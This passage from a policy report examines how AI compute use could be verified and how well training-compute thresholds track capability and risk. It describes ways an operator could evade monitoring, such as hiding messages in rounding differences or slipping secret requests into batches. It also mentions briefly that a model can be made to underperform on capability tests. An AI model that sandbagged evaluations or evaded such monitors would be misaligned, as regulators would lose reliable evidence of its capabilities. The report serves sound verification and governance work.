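This arrangement is meant to replace a computing cluster that both sides trust, which Shavit's scheme requires and which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Each side still has to rely on several things:

- The verifier relies on its own recording devices, on its own cluster in the sealed room, and on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure that no cable or radio signal bypasses them.
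- The operator relies on its own cluster and on seeing everything the verifier's devices send. Optical splitters copy the outgoing light to the operator, which recalculates the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing else.
- Both rely on the splitters. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused together, and either side can examine them under a microscope.

The sealed room is a greater risk to the operator than the recording devices, because the verifier's machines handle model parameters and customers' data there. Cankaya's draft warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A malicious machine could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, since the other side would notice that the clusters disagreed. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

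Storage is another burden. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token sent to a customer comes with about 200 bytes of packaging. If 128 chips generate 100,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 1.35 petabytes of packaging a day.

Nobody has built the full system, but stock exchanges and telephone companies already record network traffic in similar ways, and researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers on a programmable switch. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their own device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden computation out, but it would not detect the computation itself. It also can't find data centres that the operator never declared.

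Training is harder to record than inference because the chips exchange far more data. A boundary around a few hundred chips is enough for inference, but for training the boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the recording devices would have to sample the cluster's internal links. Training across several sites adds links between data centres that are difficult to secure.

### Re-running inference

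For inference, an exact match is possible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) used rented Nvidia chips to test two popular programs for running language models, mostly with texts of about 10,000 tokens. Every bit of the measured output matched when a job was repeated with the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work among chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Two A100s at different cloud companies also gave identical results.

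The exception was a routine for some models whose parameters are stored as whole numbers to save memory. It let parallel calculations add their results to a total in whatever order they finished, so the rounding changed from run to run. Switching to another routine solved the problem.

Most of the conditions stay fixed while a service is running, but the batch size changes constantly. The operator would have to record one whole number for each pass through the model, or use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version of such software reduced output by about 20 per cent, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

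The verifier doesn't need the operator's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 chips. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, and on one complete pass through it. The program is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed.

Exact results leave an operator less room to cheat. If the verifier has to accept small differences, the operator could hide messages in them. The operator could also add secret requests to a batch, but the larger batch would often change the rounding, and an exact comparison would reveal the change. The same experiments show that a secret request could still go unnoticed in some cases. With prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the results of reading the prompt. When the model was generating text, neighbouring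 batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results.

Re-running samples would stop an operator from inventing inference to cover the chip-hours it used for training. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the earlier budget, the operator declared 800 million chip-hours of inference. If each record covered the same amount of chip time, 0.1 per cent of them would cover 0.8 million chip-hours, far less than the 6.9 million needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

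A matching answer doesn't show how long the original calculation took, so the operator could still overstate the chip-hours, as it could for declared training. Exact replay can help the verifier estimate how fast the work could have run, because it confirms the batch size and software, which largely determine the speed.

Reinforcement learning is a problem here too, because the model's attempts during training are real inference and would pass a re-run. An agreement could allow only models on an approved list, identified by the hashes of their parameters. Each training update would produce a new hash, so the updated model would fail the check. But an approved model could still generate training data for a different model elsewhere, unless the verifier also tracked where the generated text went.

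### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The two sides first agree on a public statement, such as "I know parameters with this hash that turn this prompt into this answer". Software translates the statement into a large set of simple equations, called constraints, that can all hold only if the statement is true. The operator's computer fills in the private numbers and produces a short proof, which the verifier checks using public information. The verifier doesn't need a trusted cluster, because forging a proof would require breaking the cryptography. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the original calculation.

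Researchers have built such systems for inference and for single steps of fine-tuning. The first three rows of the table describe existing systems, and the last describes the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One model output | 81 million | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes on one A100 |
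| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 4 minutes on one A100 |
| Proposed system | A whole pre-training run | 100 billion to 1 trillion | Not yet measured |

Slow proofs can still be useful if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. In an example from Cankaya's draft, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. If 100 chips worked only on zkLLM proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. That would still allow almost 5 million forbidden requests a day. Existing proof systems also convert the model to simpler arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

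For training, Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the added cost to the developer at 2 to 10 per cent, because their design proves only samples of the computation. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, starting parameters and data. During training, its chips hash some of the intermediate results at every step, and devices on the network hash the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and passes the intermediate numbers to a proof program. The program checks them against the hashes and verifies a random selection of the multiplications. If 1 per cent of a table of results were wrong, checking 4,605 randomly selected entries would almost certainly reveal an error.

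The proof could also include a running total of FLOP. A developer would declare a maximum in advance and could not produce a valid proof once the total passed it. This would directly check whether the declared run stayed under a threshold, but would not cover any other runs.

The overhead figure combines measurements with projections. Making training exactly repeatable slowed a model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight H100s, and the estimate applies the same range to a model almost 60 times larger. The estimate adds another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for hashing the intermediate results, which assumes improved software. The current software adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which would bring the total to between 3 and 12 per cent. The estimate also leaves out a common way of dividing large models, in which the chips in a server share each layer. Existing settings that make this repeatable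 reduce the speed of communication between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

Under the assumptions of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a complete proof of one training step for Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. They expect all the proofs together to use a fraction of a per cent of the training budget. That would be enough for a few dozen complete steps at most, in a run that may have millions, so most challenges would have to test much smaller pieces of the computation.

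They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips. The estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems:

- **The proofs.** Researchers need a faster way to check large multiplications with rounding, and a cheaper proof of each multiplication and addition. They also have to prove the backward pass for a complete language model, which nobody has done.
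- **Repeatable training.** One slow part of the backward pass needs a repeatable version that costs less than 5 per cent, and the proof program has to handle the rounding of different makers' chips.
- **Independent evidence.** The design needs an open network device that can hash 400 gigabits a second, a standard way to match network traffic to the calculations, and a way to observe traffic inside each server. The verifier must also be able to tell random hardware errors from cheating. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B might have 100 to 1,000 such errors.
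- **Other kinds of training.** The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites.
- **Software.** Developers need a tool that converts their training code into the format the proof program reads.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the greatest risk, because if it failed they would have to redesign the method. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Thirty-six months therefore looks optimistic for a system that could check a frontier run. The gaps in coverage for mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning also matter, because developers increasingly rely on both.

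### Totals or individual workloads

These methods produce evidence about individual pieces of work, which is more detailed than a total. Cankaya argues in a draft that an agreement between rivals needs this detail. The rules he has in mind include allowing only approved models, banning uses such as covert influence campaigns, and requiring models to reason in human-readable form. Total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is little help in checking any of these rules. An approved model uses about the same computation to write a propaganda post as to write a product description of the same length. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model, so that the verifier can later test samples against whatever rules the parties have agreed on.

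A commenter on the draft objected that exact replay would be burdensome because it requires every piece of software to be repeatable, and any update could break it. The commenter argued that this burden would fall on honest and dishonest work alike and push serious projects onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference is normally repeatable already. The commenter agreed but said training is much harder to make repeatable. Measurements so far support both points.

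Secrecy is a harder problem. Checking how someone used a model requires the sealed room to process prompts and answers, and probably the model's parameters. A government might accept a power meter on the building but refuse this. Judging the purpose of a conversation also takes an AI system or a person, and either will raise false alarms. Another commenter pointed out that a cheating state could hide among these false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

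Totals can also be available sooner, because auditors can already examine developers' records and inspectors could begin counting chips without new technology. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, but engineers still have to build the equipment and test it against attackers. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification mechanisms needed years of research before they could be used.

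How much detail a verifier needs depends on the rule. A verifier can't enforce a ban on certain uses with only a total, however accurate. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs only to check the total, and a small sample may be enough. Cankaya would begin with inference and audit finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Until then, a figure for training compute would still have to rest on records, chip counts and power readings.

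## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

A perfect count of FLOP would measure only the size of a training run. To judge how dangerous the resulting model is, a regulator must make three more inferences. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes them as a chain: compute correlates with loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Errors accumulate along the chain, so if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.51. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

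### The evidence for a link

The link between compute and loss has the best evidence. When researchers train similar models at different scales, the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. If α were 0.15, ten times as much compute would cut the rest of the loss by 29 per cent, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by another 29 per cent. Each further improvement of the same proportion needs another tenfold increase, which is one reason to write thresholds as powers of ten.

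Real models roughly follow this pattern. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs tended to reach a lower loss. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differed greatly in compute but probably little in technique. The blogger fitted a curve to their scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and extended it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which, according to the post, used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the curve predicted.

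Epoch AI tested the link in reverse by estimating compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve for each benchmark to models whose compute was known, then left out one model at a time and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the error ranged from 1.1-fold to 5-fold in 90 per cent of cases. The link is fairly close, given that the largest of these models used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. The method is less useful near a threshold. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. It also gives GPT-4.5 only three times the compute of GPT-4, so either this estimate or the blogger's tenfold figure is badly wrong.

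Epoch AI fitted its curves only to fairly efficient recent models and doesn't apply them to models trained to reason at length, so the 2.2-fold error describes one generation of models. A regulator who used benchmark scores to look for false declarations, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would notice only large lies and might suspect an honest developer that had found a more efficient method.

The strongest practical argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before they train a model. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main run starts that it will cross a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can then secure its computers before there is a valuable model to steal. Capability tests can't be run until a model is trained, and users can't be counted until it is released. Compute is also harder to manipulate than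 test results. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

### From loss to danger

Training compute tracks capability and risk less closely than it tracks loss. Loss can fall smoothly while a useful ability appears quite suddenly, partly because people care about complete successes. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90 per cent of the time completes the task in 12 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it completes the task in 67 per cent of attempts.

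Erben and colleagues report that training compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task. They cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning a model of 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. Small models still seem less flexible than large ones, but a regulator may be most worried about a particular skill, such as automated hacking, and a developer could train a small model for that alone.

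Training compute is also hard to compare across types of model. Epoch AI believes that several video generators took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it found no image generator that did, even among the leading ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives this difficulty as one reason not to use compute thresholds alone.

Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who wants to misuse it, how well society can respond, and whether the same technology helps defenders more than attackers. It is also uncertain whether greater capability raises or lowers the total harm from accidents. People rely on a more capable model for more important work, so its failures matter more, but it may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

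### The same capability for less compute

Better data, model designs and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction include about 3-fold, about 6-fold, and between 16- and 60-fold. They differ partly because they count different improvements. An estimate based on the least compute used to reach a certain test score each year will be higher than one that covers only pre-training improvements, because it also includes gains from distillation and better post-training.

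If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10) / log(r) years, and a threshold set at the original level is then ten times too high. The table shows this decline for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
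| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match the capabilities of today's 10^26 FLOP models while staying just below the European threshold in a little over two years. Heim and Koessler put the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024. If the operations needed fell 3-fold a year and the price of each fell 1.35-fold a year, a rate that Erben and colleagues cite, the same capabilities would cost under $4 million after 2.1 years.

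Nobody can say with much confidence which row of the table is right. Erben and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to measure efficiency at the scale of frontier models (the most advanced at a given time). They would like regulators to pay for ablation studies, in which researchers leave out one technique at a time to measure its contribution. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a threshold that has held up for a year could lose much of its meaning within a month.

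Greater efficiency has not made the largest training runs smaller, because developers have mostly used the gains to train more capable models. A fixed compute threshold therefore still covers most frontier models, but it misses later models that match earlier frontier models using less compute. Such models can appear quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

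### More capability from post-training

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute. Reasoning training is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI described how reasoning training had weakened the link between total training compute and capability.

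Their main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, and that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. It estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total for o1 would be at most about 4.2 × 10^25. A regulator who saw only those totals would expect two very similar models. Some of the improvement came from the extra computation that o1 uses for each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

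DeepSeek saw a similar jump with R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Post-training can make a model more capable than one that took more training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but probably took less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques for reasoning let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training give the same result as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques.

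OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models make post-training experiments slower and more expensive, and it faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If GPT-5 had followed the growth of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training.

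In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would compound to more than fifty-fold over the same period. Some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, its training took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have included GPT-4.5 but might have missed the stronger GPT-5. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more likely to have included both.

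In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI thought this could not continue for much more than a year. After that, it expected developers to increase total training compute again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. Larger totals would put the strongest models back above the threshold more reliably. However, current rules add the FLOP used in pre-training and reasoning training together, even though a FLOP is not equally valuable in each.

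### Compute outside the final run

A model can also benefit from operations that a legal definition leaves out, such as those used to train a teacher model for distillation. DistilBERT, a distilled model from 2019, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. If that ratio held today, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, but distillation is now common. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth.

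Epoch AI says current regulatory counts miss the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A developer may have to generate and process millions of answers to train one. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Most rules exclude experiments, which may be the largest omission. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than training runs and serving customers combined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year and projected about $9 billion for 2025. Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5's final training run cost between $200 million and $500 million, which would be 4 to 10 per cent of the 2024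 research and development compute spending.

Developers also learn to train more efficiently through these experiments. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall. A regulator who counted the whole project would therefore have ranked the two models correctly. One pair of models is little evidence that this would usually work, especially since a developer's experiments contribute to several models at once.

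### Computation and tools added after release

A finished model often gives better results when it uses more computation on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training compute threshold as powerful as those above it. The improvement has limits, and the paper calls it doubtful that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, although it also shows a case where performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase.

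The total cost of such an increase depends on how often someone needs it. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand times as much is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which takes about 5.6 hours on one chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 10 per cent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs about $11. Few companies would pay this for every customer's question, but a criminal looking for one serious software flaw might pay it once.

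Some researchers would include inference in the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score of the form

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

where a and b are weights. If the weights were equal, ten times as much inference would make up for a tenth of the training compute. A model of 10^25 FLOP used in that way would get the same score as one of 10^26. The paper calls the approach imperfect, and the right weights probably vary between tasks. A more serious problem for a law is that the developer knows the training compute when it releases the model, but each user decides how much inference to buy. The same model could be above a combined threshold for one customer and below it for another.

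Erben and colleagues accept that extra inference weakens the link between training compute and capability. But they argue that a threshold aimed at developers isn't meant to cover extra inference, because it happens after the model leaves the developer. This is a reasonable division of responsibilities, though someone else then has to monitor how people use the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that a training threshold can identify models for early attention but can't govern what happens to them later.

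Tools also make training compute a less reliable measure of capability, because they can improve a model's performance without a larger training run. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and software, and Epoch AI considers the combination far more capable at coding than the model alone. OpenAI's o3 also scored significantly higher with tools than without them.

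### Models over the threshold but behind the frontier

As chips get cheaper and companies build more data centres, ordinary models also cross a fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross it. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

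| Models | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all years | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all years | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row stays almost constant while the others grow. The medians imply about 32 new models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028, but only about 15 a year within a factor of ten of the largest model's compute. In 2028, more than two thirds of the new models over the threshold would have less than a tenth of the largest model's compute. Epoch AI has separately forecast over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

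Public data allow only a partial check of these forecasts. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. That fits a forecast of 45 by the end of the year. Two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The list ends in mid-2025, so it can't be used to check the forecasts of 77 and 24 for the end of 2026.

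Even the 2025 count is uncertain. Epoch AI describes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and eight of the models have no figure because their developers published too little. Kumar and Manning also expect their medians to be somewhat low, since their data leave out less prominent models. Projections by Erben and colleagues for August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007, so a regulator using them would have little idea how many staff to hire.

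### Thresholds as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they would use only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, such as protecting it from theft. The test results would then determine what further restrictions were necessary, and the developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary.

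Other laws use simple thresholds in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although a platform with slightly fewer users may pose similar risks.

This works well for unremarkable models above the threshold, as long as the regulator can deal with them quickly. An unnecessary evaluation wastes money, but it doesn't keep a harmless model off the market. The AI Act also lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

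The argument for using training compute as a first filter is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. A first filter has to catch nearly every dangerous model, because the ones it misses don't go on to the later tests. Greater efficiency, distillation and extra inference all increase the number of capable models it misses. The European Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but only if it notices the model.

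Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would let European regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That seems like the wrong direction for a first filter unless the Commission can't handle the larger number of models. A higher threshold can miss a leading model, as the case of GPT-5 shows, while a lower one mainly adds short investigations.

### Revising the threshold

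Almost everyone who supports thresholds also wants regulators to revise them. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly ones. They disagree more about the purpose of the revisions than about the timetable, and the purpose determines whether the threshold should rise or fall.

A regulator who wants to see new capabilities first should raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But the compute needed for existing capabilities would fall below a rising threshold sooner than below a fixed one. If the compute needed for a capability starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls 3-fold a year, it would reach a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years. If the threshold instead rose from 10^25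 FLOP by 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as training compute has grown, this would take 11 months.

A regulator who wants to track a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, has to lower the compute threshold over time. After two years of 3-fold annual improvements, the threshold would need to fall from 10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP. This could bring many more models above the threshold. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, 19 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP and four exceeded 10^25.

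No single number can cover both the frontier and older capabilities. Erben and colleagues would use it for the frontier and deal with older capabilities through other rules. They think society may have built defences by the time a capability becomes cheap. That may be true of some cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to repair software. It is much less clear for biological weapons, because a cheap model may reach more malicious people before anyone has a good defence.

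Developers can also manipulate a moving threshold. If the regulator links it to the largest known run, a developer could raise the threshold for itself and everyone else by announcing a bigger run. And revising the threshold can't restore the link between compute and capability if developers get most of their improvements from post-training, inference or tools. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold so far that it covered a great many ordinary models.

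### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute a project uses, which is the most direct way to account for distillation and omitted experiments. But this count would be harder to verify, because an auditor would have to decide which experiments contributed to which model. Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity is unavoidable.

A fuller count doesn't account for efficiency gains, since a developer can use research that somebody else paid for and published. It also leaves out extra inference or tools used after release, and it would still treat a FLOP of reasoning training as equal to one of pre-training. Epoch AI suggests research on better measures, but says nobody yet understands how the different uses of compute contribute to capability or affect one another. Any weights a regulator chose now would therefore be largely guesses.

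### Adding capability tests

Capability tests address more of these failures than any other remedy. They measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. If testers also give the model tools and plenty of inference compute, they can find abilities that an ordinary benchmark would miss. A regulator could also use high scores on public benchmarks to notice models that fall below the compute threshold.

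Tests have their own weaknesses. They come after the main training run, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the score, and testers may miss an ability the model has. A developer can also make a model underperform deliberately, or submit a different version from the one it releases. These are good reasons to keep compute as a second trigger, because it would be hard for a developer to hide both a large training run and a strong capability.

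*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute threshold for pausing development, with capability tests used to adjust the threshold over time. It rejects tests as the main trigger because they can't detect dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Compute has some advantage here, since a very large run deserves attention even if nobody knows what to look for. But a small run could also produce a model with an unexpected danger, and neither method would find it.

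Neither training compute nor a capability test shows how many people will use a model. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest also counting users, so that a regulator can find models whose influence comes from wide use.

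## What counts of users, tokens and actions measure

Once a model is in use, a regulator can count the people who use it, the text it processes or the actions it takes. Several companies usually hold the records for these counts. A developer may offer its model through its own chatbot, a cloud company and thousands of customers' products, but it can count users directly only in the chatbot.

Some of the counts concern agents. An agent is a model running in software that lets it make tool calls, see the results and continue until it finishes a task.

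| Unit | Who holds the record | What the count leaves out | How duplicates arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users: accounts opened with a service | The company that runs the service | People without an account, or who share one | One person opens several accounts |
| Monthly active users: people or accounts that used a service in a given month | The company that runs the service | People who reach the model through another company's product | One person uses several accounts, devices or services |
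| Requests: inputs sent to a model for a response | The company hosting the model, and often the customer | The length and purpose of the work | Software repeats a failed request, or two companies log the same one |
| Tokens: units of text that a model reads or writes | The company hosting the model | The purpose of the text | The model reads the same text again in later requests |
| Running agents: agents at work at a given moment | Whoever runs the agent software | Agents that start and finish between two counts | One agent starts another, and both record the start |
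| Tool calls: a model's requests to outside software | The software that runs the tools | What the tool did | Two monitoring programs record the same call |
| Actions: steps that change something outside the system | The owner of whatever changed, such as a mail server | Changes that the owner doesn't log or share | The agent's log and the owner's log both include the change |

### One task in every unit

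Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear old files out of a shared folder and tell the team. The agent's software calls the model ten times in six minutes. In each of the first nine calls, the model writes 300 tokens, including a tool call, and the tool returns 700 tokens of results. In the tenth, the model writes a 1,000-token report. Seven of the tool calls only list or read files. One runs a script that deletes 1,000 files, and one sends an email to 40 people.

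The model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the software sends the whole transcript again each time. If the request and the agent's standing instructions take up 2,000 tokens, the first call has an input of 2,000 tokens, the second 3,000 and the tenth 11,000. With c tokens at the start and a more after each call, n calls have a total input of

n × c + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

This task uses 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 input tokens, although the finished transcript has only 12,000. A task with twenty such calls would use 230,000 input tokens and have a transcript of 22,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by about 3.5, so token counts can grow much faster than the amount of work.

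| Unit | Count for this task |
|---|---|
| Registered users | 1 |
| Monthly active users | 1, if one task is enough to count as active |
| Requests | 1 from the employee, 10 to the model |
| Tokens | 12,000 in the transcript, or 65,000 read and 3,700 written |
| Running agents | 1, for six minutes |
| Tool calls | 9 |
| Actions | 2 tool calls that changed something, or 1,040 changes (1,000 deleted files and 40 delivered emails) |

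### Which tokens count

The company hosting a model often saves the intermediate results for text the model has already read, so that its chips don't have to repeat the calculation. Tokens that use these saved results are called cached tokens. If the cache covers everything sent in the previous call, 54,000 of the 65,000 input tokens are cached and 11,000 are new.

Caching makes it hard to convert tokens into compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the 11,000 new tokens and 3,700 output tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP. Without a cache, the same task would take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, nearly five times as much.

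OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the input total should include cached tokens, so the example would have 65,000 input tokens. GitHub's *Effective Tokens Specification* (2026) instead defines a weighted unit that counts a new input token as 1, a cached one as 0.1 and an output token as 4. The task then comes to 11,000 + 5,400 + 14,800 = 31,200 effective tokens, before applying a multiplier for the model used.

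The specification warns against charging for cached tokens twice, but its raw total is ambiguous because it uses "input tokens" to mean newly processed tokens in one place and all reported input, including cached tokens, in another. The raw total adds input, cached and output tokens, so it comes to 68,700 under the first definition and 122,700 under the second. GitHub dropped effective tokens as its preferred unit in June 2026, two months after publishing the specification, and replaced them with a credit worth one US cent. Credits are useful for budgeting, but a drop in credits could mean either less use or lower prices.

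Token counts can also disagree because of hidden text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the host may charge for these tokens without showing them to the customer. If the model in the example wrote 500 reasoning tokens in each call, it would produce 8,700 output tokens, and the customer might see only 3,700 of them. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry added fields for cached tokens in version 1.40 of its conventions and for reasoning tokens in version 1.41. Software that follows an older version may not count these tokens separately.

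### Published usage figures

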